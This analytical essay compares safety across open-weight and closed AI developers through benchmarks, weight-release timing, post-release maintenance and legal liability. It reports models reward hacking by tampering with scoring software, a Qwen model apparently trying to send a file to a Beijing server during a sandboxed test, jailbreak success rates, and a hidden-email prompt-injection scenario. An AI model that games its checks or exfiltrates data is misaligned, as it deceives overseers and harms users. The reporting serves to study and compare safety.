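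In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the five developers of open-weight models did better than the eight closed ones overall and in every area. IBM and AI21 account for that lead. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30 percent and were all in the bottom half, so openness alone does not produce high scores.

### Open models compared with other open models

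Companies can write good documents about bad models, so tests of the models are better evidence. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran five public safety tests on Claude and three open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.55 out of 100 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.90. Moonshot's Kimi practically tied with Claude, and Nemotron was within 1.4 points of it. The chip maker's model therefore scored well above one model seller's open model and slightly below another's.

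An August 2026 update to F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2025) had similar results. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 94.65 for security, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 94.68. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 93.18, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini scored 92.37. F5 sells security products, and Ubicloud may gain customers if businesses come to trust open models.

These results contradict the prediction that chip makers' and cloud companies' models will comply with more harmful requests than model sellers' open models. But the tests may be too easy. Ubicloud found that three of its four models refused 96 to 99 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a well-known public test. A model trained on public prompts, deliberately or not, can score well without being much harder to misuse.

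Nvidia did badly on a harder test. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan invited people to attack 24 models and recorded the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attacks succeeded most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent, and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent.

Human attackers change their approach when a model refuses, so this contest is probably closer to real misuse than a fixed list of prompts. Super VL is also a different model from Ultra, and Nvidia may have trained it less thoroughly. But comparing Super VL with Terra mixes the effect of revenue with the effect of openness, since Terra is closed. It would be better to compare Super VL with open models from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai under the same attacks.

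### Closed models compared with other closed models

The best evidence that revenue matters comes from closed American models, which don't differ in openness or national law. Gray Swan measured how often single attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeded. It also measured how often models engaged in reward hacking, or cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores the result. Lower figures are better on both measures.

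| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Google's model did worse on all three. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

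The nonprofit FAR.AI found the same division in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to get four closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's broke at little cost. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models that FAR.AI tested, but Gray Swan's newer figures suggest that Google still trails.

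The two companies that depend most on selling models have the safest closed models. But Google's results do not fit the critics' explanation, which is that other companies fix faults their customers notice and neglect harm to outsiders. Customers are the first to suffer when an agent cheats on its work, yet Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. Its rate on biological misuse, which would harm outsiders, was only about twice Astra's. These results look more like those of a company that is behind on safety training in general than one whose safety priorities follow from its advertising revenue.

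Google also charges for Gemini, so it has much the same reason as OpenAI to protect that product. And because only Anthropic and OpenAI are in the better-performing group, anything else they share could explain the result. For instance, both had founders who spoke of AI as potentially catastrophic long before it brought in much money.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of whether a company's source of revenue predicts safety would compare models that are similarly capable, offer the same access to their weights, and were released at about the same time under the same law. It would also have to account for differences in who runs the companies.

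Test conditions need as much care as the choice of models. *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes an index that combines five evaluations and rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The firm tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open models on local machines without safety filters, as a determined attacker would.

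Testing open models without their recommended filters is a sensible way to measure danger, but the results don't reflect the filters Nvidia publishes. To measure a developer's effort, testers should run each model both with and without the developer's recommended filter. A third test, run after someone has tried to train away the model's refusals, would show how much protection remains against an expert attacker.

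Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of enterprise risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right answer on these often depends on judgment or context. Covering only harms that nearly everyone condemns makes the definitions harder to game, but a rating firm that wants to compare companies should choose its categories without those companies' help.

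Rankings also depend on how much each kind of harm counts. *aiXamine* (2026) weighted the same safety, security and privacy results differently for different uses of a model. Among the top 15 models, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27 percent of pairs on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, ranked first for open research and fourteenth for help with code. A researcher could probably make chip makers look careless or careful by choosing different weights. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before they see the scores, and report harm to outsiders separately from harm to customers.

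The main problem is the small number of companies, and testing with more prompts would only make each model's score more precise. If a model complies with a tenth of harmful requests, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points in a test with 30 requests and about 1.3 in a test with 500. With nine companies and at least five possible causes that often occur together, no statistical method can reliably separate the causes.

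Comparing differences within companies would help. Take the safety score of Google's closed model minus that of its open model, and subtract the same difference for OpenAI:

D = (Gemini − Gemma) − (GPT − gpt-oss)

Suppose Gemini scored 95 and Gemma 80, while GPT scored 97 and gpt-oss 90. Google's gap would be 15 points and OpenAI's 7, so D, the difference between the gaps, would be 8 points. That would suggest that Google neglects its free models more than OpenAI does. Subtracting one model's score from the other's within each company removes the effects of leadership and national law that apply equally to all its models. Subtracting one company's gap from the other's then removes the usual effect of openness. Differences in size would remain, since Gemma is much smaller than Gemini. Testers would also have to choose a GPT model of similar age to gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025.

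This method does not work for Nvidia, which has no closed Nemotron models. Testers would have to compare Nemotron with open models of similar ability from American companies whose main business is selling models. OpenAI is the obvious source, but one company would again be a very small sample.

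## Staged release and the decision to publish the weights

There are too few companies for test scores to show whether a company's source of revenue affects its caution. Release decisions provide some evidence, because they have public dates and companies often give reasons for them. Publishing the weights is also the most important choice a company makes about a free model, since it can't take them back afterwards.

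### Why nobody can take weights back

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's help. On the first day, Meta put Muse Spark Open on download sites run by Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, and advertised that it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta could ask all four sites to remove it, but people who already had the weights could keep using and sharing them, and a stricter license would stop only those who complied with it.

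Publishing a model's weights makes its flaws more harmful. Suppose a flaw causes harm of h a month. A company that hosts the model and fixes the flaw after d months limits the harm to hd. If it has published the weights, criminals can use the flawed version for as long as it is useful to them, say T months, and the harm is hT. With d = 0.5 and T = 18, publishing makes the flaw 36 times as harmful.

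A hosted trial before publication gives the company a chance to find the flaw in time. If the model has such a flaw with probability p, and the trial reveals it with probability q, the trial prevents expected harm of

pqh(T − d)

With invented values of p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and h = $2 million, the trial avoids $1.75 million of harm. A company that bears a fifth of the harm saves only $350,000, so it will skip the trial if waiting costs it more.

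The cost of delaying the release of a model's weights depends on what the company sells. Moonshot and Alibaba charge for hosted access, and nobody else can host the model until they publish the weights, so a hosted-only trial period may increase their income. Nvidia has less to gain from a delay because it sells hardware whoever hosts the model. A hosted-only period at Moonshot or Alibaba may therefore reflect caution, commercial interest or both.

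### What a company can do first

Outside testers can find faults while the company can still fix them. Before the first Muse Spark launched, an external team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in its assistant, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Hosting the model lets the company watch how people use it. Meta monitors live traffic with automated systems so it can deal with unexpected problems quickly. But a month without incidents on the company's servers shows little about what criminals could do with the weights, because users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it freely. To find out, the company has to retrain the model for hacking or weapons work itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Fixes to the server's filters also don't carry over to the released weights.

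A company could also let a few cloud companies host the model before it allows downloads. The hosts could keep logs and switch the model off if something went wrong. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on October 15, so Meta had the partners to do this, but it allowed downloads the same day.

Releasing smaller versions first is an older method. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared spam and offensive output, and published smaller versions in the meantime. It released the full weights nine months later, as RedMonk recounts. However, a small model is an imperfect test of a large one because some dangerous abilities may appear only in the large one.

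Removing dangerous material from the training data probably offers the most lasting protection, because attackers find it harder to reverse than refusals.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, where the tier a company may use depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. A company following this approach would move to the next stage when it had the evidence it needed, however long that took.

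### How long companies wait

RedMonk thinks companies once delayed publishing weights mainly for safety reviews, but now delay mostly for commercial reasons. It found that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model appears, while American companies often take 100 days or more, if they publish them at all.

Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was therefore about as long as usual for a Chinese model, so its length is not evidence of caution. The company's stated reason for the hold and its tests with security partners are still evidence of caution.

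| Model | Announced or first hosted | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 3.1, largest version | April 2024 | July 2024 | 96 days |
| Meta: Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Never | None |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | October 15, 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | 11 days |
| Alibaba: Qwen4-Max | November 11, 2026 | No plan announced | None |
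| Nvidia: Nemotron 4 Super | December 1, 2026 | Expected early 2027 | At least a month |

### Meta

Meta published Llama 2 the day it announced the model, but the delay between announcement and publication grew for later models. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might become less open.

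The first Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, seemed to confirm that reading. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

Meta had a good safety reason for keeping this model closed. The model was high risk without its safeguards, some of which worked only on Meta's servers, and according to its report, Meta approved the model only for use in Meta AI. The Next Web (2026) preferred a commercial explanation, that a company trying to catch up with its rivals does not want to show them its technical advances. Both explanations may be true. Meta's own rules barred it from publishing the weights without stronger safeguards, so this case does not show whether it would have withheld them for commercial reasons alone.

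On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive license, and Zuckerberg said developers would also get access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). His essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published that day, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". On this view, spreading powerful AI widely is a safety measure, because the greater danger is that a few institutions control it.

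Meta published the promised weights on October 15, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark Open. Meta gave it extra safety training before release, so people's experience with the version hosted on Meta's servers is only a partial guide to its behavior.

By then Meta had newer models to sell. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The closed Muse Wonder followed on October 12. Meta loses fewer paying customers by publishing an older model, and criminals gain less new capability from it, so Meta has both a commercial and a safety reason to wait for a successor before publishing a model's weights.

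Meta's later choices could help show whether sales or safety determines when it publishes weights. If it publishes each model soon after a better one goes on sale, whatever the risk rating, sales probably set the schedule. Keeping an outdated model closed because of its test results would suggest a safety motive. The first Muse Spark may be an example, since Meta has replaced it several times, apparently without publishing its weights. However, few developers would want them now, so Meta may also have little commercial reason to publish them.

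The license for Muse Spark Open is a clearer sign of commercial interest. Meta says its limited commercial terms let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others can't. These limits protect Meta's revenue, but they wouldn't deter criminals, who would ignore the license.

### Moonshot

Moonshot is a useful comparison because it sells access to its models. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and paid interface on October 24, 2026. In the launch post, it promised to publish the weights by November 4, and it published them that day.

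During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting security flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks the model practiced later, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without this removal. Each received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defenses switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered one solved 81.0 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1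 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal therefore took away about a sixth of the new model's improvement over Kimi K3.

An attacker can make up for the filtered model's lower success rate by trying more often. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the filtered model would need four or five attempts to do what the unfiltered one did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it may need somewhat more than that.

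Even so, safety explains the removal better than sales do. Moonshot gave up some ability that security companies might have paid for, and it published figures showing how modest the effect was. But it may also have had a commercial reason, since a visible precaution could help it keep its American customers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the announcement with growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks, and US officials had discussed banning Chinese models three months before the announcement.

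The 11-day wait is weaker evidence of caution. Moonshot chose the date for publishing the weights before the public had used the model, so if a serious problem had emerged in the first week, the company would have had to break its promise or publish anyway. The wait also meant that only Moonshot could sell access to K3.1 Pro for those 11 days.

Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not extend what AI can do in hacking. The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that anyone could use three months earlier. Moonshot also expects publication to help defenders, such as teams checking old code that few people review for security.

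This principle allows more dangerous releases whenever closed models improve. It also doesn't account for access. A stronger closed model may refuse a criminal's request, or its provider may suspend the account, so the criminal could get more help from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot made the comparison on an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't check it.

### Alibaba

Alibaba opened a limited preview of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on November 11, 2026, and made it generally available five days later (TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). It did not publish the weights. Alibaba was largely returning to its old practice, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships. The previous model, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published,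 according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba plans to open small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later (TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*).

Alibaba does not seem to have given a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Safety would be a weak reason, because people could already download Kimi K3.1, which was better at some kinds of programming. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Qwen4-Max scored 48.5. Qwen4-Max beat every competitor on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba reported.

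Alibaba's interest in sales explains the decision better. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of an earlier design, but Alibaba redesigned three main parts for Qwen4-Max. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. With the weights, rival cloud companies could offer the same savings. This explanation is incomplete because the smaller Qwen4 models will presumably reveal much of the new design.

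Alibaba worked on the model's safety even though it kept the model closed. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills and kept data for finding and fixing flaws. It also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba does not seem to have published a score for the effect of the removal.

Alibaba may have done this work partly to prepare for the smaller open models, or to reassure customers. In October the AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Business buyers would notice that kind of fault.

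### Nvidia

Nvidia often announces a model well before anyone can download it. In December 2025 it announced all three sizes of Nemotron 3, but only Nano was ready, and it promised Super and Ultra for the first half of 2026. Nemotron 4 Super will also arrive weeks or months after its announcement.

These gaps resemble staged release, but Nvidia does not seem to have attributed them to safety tests. A company can announce a model before it finishes training, and an early announcement encourages developers to wait for Nemotron instead of adopting Qwen or Kimi. Nvidia can also release models quickly. Its catalog entry *Muse Glimmer* (2026) shows that it offered Meta's model on the day Meta announced it.

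Publishing Nano first did give Nvidia some experience before it released the larger models, though it could not see most of the misuse.

If Nvidia disclosed when it finished training each model, outsiders could see how long it waited before releasing the weights. A long wait would be stronger evidence of caution at Nvidia than at Moonshot or Alibaba, because Nvidia has no closed version of Nemotron to sell in the meantime.

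### The US voluntary review

In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. RedMonk reports that a trade association of small start-ups objected within two days, and that Jensen Huang shared the industry's joint letter two days later.

The government was also creating a voluntary safety review for advanced models. MacCarthy wrote in August that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributed this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. His source is unclear. His article is an opinion piece about a program he called secretive, and neither the government nor Nvidia seems to have confirmed his account.

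Nvidia's public campaign included the July letter, which opposed restrictions on open weights. Axios reported that Nvidia's security alliance also asked for regulations that treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". MacCarthy himself says the campaign was aimed at export controls and similar restrictions, and that it "overshot its mark". Nvidia may therefore have helped win an exemption it never publicly requested.

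If the exemption exists, it covers the models for which a review before release matters most. When officials discover a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, they can ask the company to switch the model off, but a company can't recall weights it has published. The exemption could also be hard to apply to a model like Muse Spark 1.2, which was closed for about ten weeks while Meta was promising to publish its weights. A company might avoid the review by promising to publish and then delaying.

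There are practical arguments for leaving open models out. The government can test published weights without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and Chinese companies might ignore an American review. But tests after publication can only warn people about a dangerous model.

MacCarthy thinks the United States could influence Chinese companies by requiring them to follow its safety rules if they want access to the American market. Exempting open models gives up that leverage, and he noted that talks with China on AI safety were due to begin in September. He also doubts that the review is really voluntary, since the government could threaten export controls or other action against a company that refuses.

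### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. This later agreement applies to Nvidia whether or not its models count as frontier models under the company's own definition. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

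On December 3, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The same deadlines apply to a chip maker, an ad-funded company and companies that sell models, which is close to the equal treatment MacCarthy wants. But the six companies do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models. The six also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may choose an auditor without knowing exactly what it will have to check.

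An auditor with access to internal records could establish when a company finished a model, what its tests showed and who approved the release. A company can correct a hosted model if the auditor finds a fault after release, but it cannot recall published weights, so the audit of an open model has to take place before the weights are published.

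## Support after release

Some faults will get past any audit, so what a company does after releasing a model also matters. It can monitor use, correct the weights, update the guardrails, give outsiders an address for reporting faults, warn users about incidents and give notice before retiring the model.

Software companies have long offered most of these, but for faults in code. An AI model also depends on code to load and run it, and programmers can repair that code with an ordinary patch. Weights are harder to repair, because the developer has to retrain the model and then check that it has not become worse at something else. A company can therefore sell good support for the code without repairing the weights.

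### The same fault in a hosted and a downloaded model

A researcher might find a sentence that makes a model ignore its safety training. A criminal could type the same sentence to get help with malware, or hide it in an email to hijack a company's AI agent.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the report | Staff reproduce the fault and search their logs for people who have used it | Staff reproduce the fault but cannot see whether anyone has used it |
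| First protection | Staff add a filter that covers every customer at once | The developer publishes a filter, and each user decides whether to install it |
| Warning | The company emails every account holder | The developer posts a notice that existing users may never see |
| Correction | The company retrains the model and moves customers to the new version | The developer publishes new weights, which users must download and test |
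| Old version | The company switches it off | It keeps working |

Businesses that have adapted a downloaded model have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected version and test the result again, because the new weights don't include their changes.

Suppose that 10,000 businesses run the faulty model, 60 percent replace it in the first month, and half of the remaining users do so each month after that. After three months, 1,000 businesses would still be running the old version, and criminals using the model would have no reason to replace it. By then, attackers could have learned what to look for from the developer's notice.

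### Paid and free support at Nvidia

Nvidia's *What are the benefits and downsides of open models* lists "vendor-operated updates" among what users of open models give up. Nvidia expects these users to secure their systems and monitor the model's output themselves. On another page, the company promotes the lack of updates as an advantage, because a self-hosted model keeps behaving the same way when other vendors change or retire theirs. A bank that has spent months testing an agent may well want that consistency, but it also means that the model's faults remain.

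In Nvidia's risk framework, Simkin and colleagues mention steps the company could take after a release: restoring an earlier version, withdrawing a model, rehearsing emergencies and warning other developers through Nvidia's security bulletins. Once people have downloaded the weights, the warning is the most useful of these, because restoring an earlier version or withdrawing the model only affects people who haven't downloaded it yet. The framework sets no deadline for any of these steps.

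Nvidia sells more support through AI Enterprise, a software subscription that includes NIM packages. Each usually contains a model and the programs needed to run it. According to Nvidia's *General FAQ*, a subscription starts at $4,500 a year per graphics processor, or about $1 an hour in the cloud.

Nvidia's subscription covers the programs that run the model but excludes "output that may be generated by the models or the models themselves". A customer can ask Nvidia to fix a flaw in the server software that lets an intruder steal data, but apparently can't ask for a fix if Nemotron leaks the same data by following an instruction hidden in an email.

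Nvidia offers four levels of maintenance, which differ mainly in how long users can stay on one version and still get fixes. The table combines Nvidia's *NIM Offerings* with the support periods in Nvidia's *Application Layer Software*.

| Level | Price | Security fixes | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIM | Free | None promised | Public forum |
| Feature Branch | Free | In the next version, usually monthly | Public forum, or Nvidia staff with a subscription |
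| Production Branch | Subscription | Monthly for nine months | Nvidia staff |
| Long-Term Support Branch | Subscription | Quarterly for three years | Nvidia staff |

Free users can therefore get many of the same security fixes, but they have to accept each new version with its other changes. Subscribers get the fixes without those changes, along with "priority notifications" of new fixes and agreed response times. Some of the fixes come from open-source projects such as PyTorch. Nvidia's *Choosing the Right Release Branch* explains that the paid branches use versions of these projects that their maintainers keep fixing for a long time. Anyone can get those fixes directly from the projects.

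Nvidia is less clear about who may use the free levels in production. In its FAQ, it requires a subscription for any production use, but in *NIM Offerings* it recommends the Feature Branch for production and lists it as free "under the applicable license terms".

The basic NIM level is the quickest. Nvidia aims to have a package ready within about 72 hours of a new model's release, after checking that it works on a few types of processor. That is too little time to test the model for dangerous abilities, so users at this level depend on whatever testing the original developer did.

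Nvidia's longest support period, three years, does not apply to language models. The current three-year branch contains only programs for building and running models. The current nine-month branch contains models, including Nemotron 3 Nano, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025 and added it to the paid branch in May 2026. In September, Nvidia announced that support would end in January 2027, about 13 months after the model's release. According to Nvidia's *End of Life Notices*, the package will get no security patches after that. Nvidia suggests moving to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning or to a general package that can run various models. Nvidia tells customers to check quality, performance and processor capacity before they switch, but doesn't mention checking which requests the new model refuses.

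The notices are also confusing in places. Nvidia lists the Llama 3.1 70B package as unsupported since July 2026 and directs users to Llama 3.3 70B in the latest paid branch. But the contents list for that branch includes Llama 3.1 70B and omits Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital running the older package would have to ask Nvidia whether it still gets patches.

In January 2026, Nvidia ended paid support for Morpheus, its software for detecting cyberattacks with AI, and sent subscribers to the public code, which it maintains "on a best-effort basis". Nvidia still fixes security flaws there when it can, but no longer on a schedule.

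### Retirement and monitoring in the cloud

Microsoft and Amazon both rent out open models made by other companies, and both publish rules for retiring them. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, a finished model normally stays available for 18 months, and Microsoft gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. Microsoft can retire a model sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

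A company that hosts a model may still be slow to correct the model itself. Microsoft keeps a finished model's weights fixed, and its security patches are meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. If researchers find that the model gives dangerous advice, Microsoft can change the filters around it, but customers keep using the same weights until they move to another version. For many models, Microsoft switches customers automatically when the old version retires. Customers can decline the upgrade, but then their service stops working.

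AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out models through its Bedrock service. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model stays available for at least 12 months, including six months' notice of retirement. In the model's final three months, its developer may raise the price. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days. OpenAI's own terms apply to its model GPT-6.1 Sol and allow exceptions for safety.

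On September 30, 2026, AWS gave notice that it will stop offering 26 open-weight models on March 30, 2027. The models come from nine developers, including Nvidia, Google, Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot. AWS gave no reasons, but a shared date for so many unrelated models suggests a routine withdrawal rather than a response to faults. AWS generally gives the same six months' notice for Anthropic's Claude models, so customers get similar warning whether a model came from a chip maker, an ad-funded company or a company that sells models.

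Once Anthropic and its partners stop hosting an old Claude model, the public can no longer use it, but customers can download a retired Llama model and run it privately. They then lose the cloud company's monitoring and maintenance, so retiring an open model may leave some users with less oversight than before.

Microsoft analyzes requests and answers for the models it sells directly, looking for harmful content and patterns that suggest misuse. Customers need Microsoft's approval to change the filters or the monitoring. Some customers with confidential data are exempt from human review, although Microsoft warned in 2025 that this may make detection less accurate.

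An Azure customer can also put a model's weights on rented dedicated machines, which the customer manages. Microsoft scans the packages of models it sells directly to find flaws that could leak data, but it does not scan all the other models in its catalog. The same weights can therefore be monitored closely, lightly or not at all, depending on how someone runs them.

AWS promises less, saying that Bedrock "might implement" automated checks for breaches of AWS's rules or the model developer's. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* says AWS is responsible for incidents in the service itself, while customers handle those on their own side. If a hosted Llama agent deletes a customer's files because of a badly written instruction, the customer would probably have to deal with it.

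Cloud companies don't necessarily support their own models better than other companies' models. Microsoft provides service guarantees and its own support staff for the models it sells directly. Microsoft's retirement schedule includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 in that group, but lists Microsoft's own Phi-4 models under "partners and community". Amazon kept the largest Llama 3.1 on Bedrock for about two years. It planned to end its own Nova Premier after less than 17 months as it shifted resources to a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. These companies probably maintain the models that customers pay to use, whoever made them.

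### Llama after Meta's newer models closed

Meta does not seem to have promised a support period for any Llama model. Businesses that want a maintained version have depended on the companies that host or package the models.

Microsoft retired Llama 2 in June 2025, about two years after its release, and suggested newer Llama models as replacements. It set June 13, 2026 as the last day for five Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models but named no replacements. On Bedrock, five Llama models stopped working in July 2026 in the regions that AWS lists. Seven more, including both Llama 4 models, are among the 26 models due to stop in March 2027.

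Meta's decision to make Muse Spark a closed model did not cause these retirements, since cloud companies retire old models anyway, but it left Llama users without an obvious replacement. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next open model for general use, Muse Glimmer, 16 months later. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced that several popular programs could run the new model from the day of its release.

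Glimmer is still an awkward replacement for many Llama models. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* describes its design as similar to Google's Gemma. A business that had fine-tuned Llama would have to repeat the fine-tuning on Glimmer. Glimmer also needs nearly four times as much memory for its weights as the popular Llama 3.1 8B at the same precision.

Meta's use policy for Llama lists separate addresses where outsiders can report faults in the model, risky answers, security bugs and misuse. Meta does not seem to have published how many reports it received or what it changed as a result.

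In September 2024, the security company Oligo told Meta about a flaw in Llama Stack, a set of tools for building on Llama, that could let an attacker run programs on somebody else's server. Meta released a fix 11 days later. But Meta does not seem to have published corrected weights in response to a report of dangerous behavior in a Llama model.

### Fixes and withdrawals

Public cases of a company correcting or withdrawing an open-weight model for safety reasons are rare. Nvidia's end-of-life notices and the retirement schedules of Microsoft and AWS do not give a safety fault as the reason for ending any model, although the two cloud companies rarely give reasons at all. The best-known cases involve Microsoft, Meta and Google:

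- **WizardLM-2.** Microsoft researchers published this model in April 2024 and took it down about a day later. They explained that they had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before release. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon posted copies.
- **Galactica.** Meta launched a public demonstration of this scientific model in November 2022 and closed it after three days, because users had shown that it produced convincing nonsense. The weights remained available.
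- **Gemma.** In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, but developers could still download the model.

All three companies acted within days. Microsoft tried to withdraw the weights and failed, while Meta and Google only closed a website. Closing the website probably protected casual users, who were the most likely to believe a false answer, but it did not affect copies that people had already built into their own products.

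None of these companies corrected its model and asked users to replace the old copy. Developers usually leave corrections to the next model. Nvidia, for example, released Lightning about eight months after Nano, and Lightning may well have fewer faults. But customers can't tell which known faults a new model fixes unless the developer lists them, as software companies do for security patches.

Companies that sell models do not clearly support their free models any better. Despite its testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI does not seem to have published corrected weights since releasing the model in August 2025. Critics predicted the lack of fixes from chip makers, cloud companies and ad-funded companies, but it therefore does not show that these companies' source of revenue is the cause.

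Nvidia has a good opportunity to set an example by correcting Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Scale AI's experiments showed a way to make the model decline more requests to profile people, and it takes few resources. Scale published the results only on December 1, 2026, so it is too early to expect a corrected version.

### Whether paid support protects anyone else

The argument that selling support makes a company maintain its models is partly right. Subscriptions give Nvidia a reason to pay engineers to fix its software every month, and free users benefit when the fixes reach the next free version. Nvidia's commitment to Morpheus weakened when the software left the subscription, which suggests that the money matters.

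Nvidia's subscription gives it little reason to repair Nemotron. Nvidia charges per processor, so, as with chip sales, it earns the same if an unhappy customer switches to another company's model. Cloud companies that host many developers' models are in a similar position, because a customer who gives up on one model can rent another from them.

Critics are also partly right that paid support leaves free users unprotected. Even with access to free fixes, a small clinic that can't afford a subscription may stay on an old version because it has nobody to test the new one, and its patients would suffer if an intruder stole their records.

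If Nvidia's paid subscription included fixes for Nemotron, Nvidia could give the same fixes to everyone, because copying corrected weights costs almost nothing. Subscribers would still have reasons to pay, since they would get help from Nvidia's staff and a version that does not change every month. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it could also put a warning on the page of any model with a serious known fault and name the version that replaces it.

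## Legal duties and liability for models given away

Nvidia can choose whether to fix flaws in its Nemotron models, and until now it has had little legal reason to do so. That may change after December 9, 2026, when new EU rules on defective products begin to cover software.

Some laws relax a company's duties based on the model's price and license, so a chip maker that gives a model away can get the same relief as a university. Other laws base those duties on the business around the model, so giving it away makes no difference.

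| Rule | When it applies | What counts | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: exemption for open models | Open license, no charge, published weights, no systemic risk | The model's own terms | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Very capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Neither price nor business | In force since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
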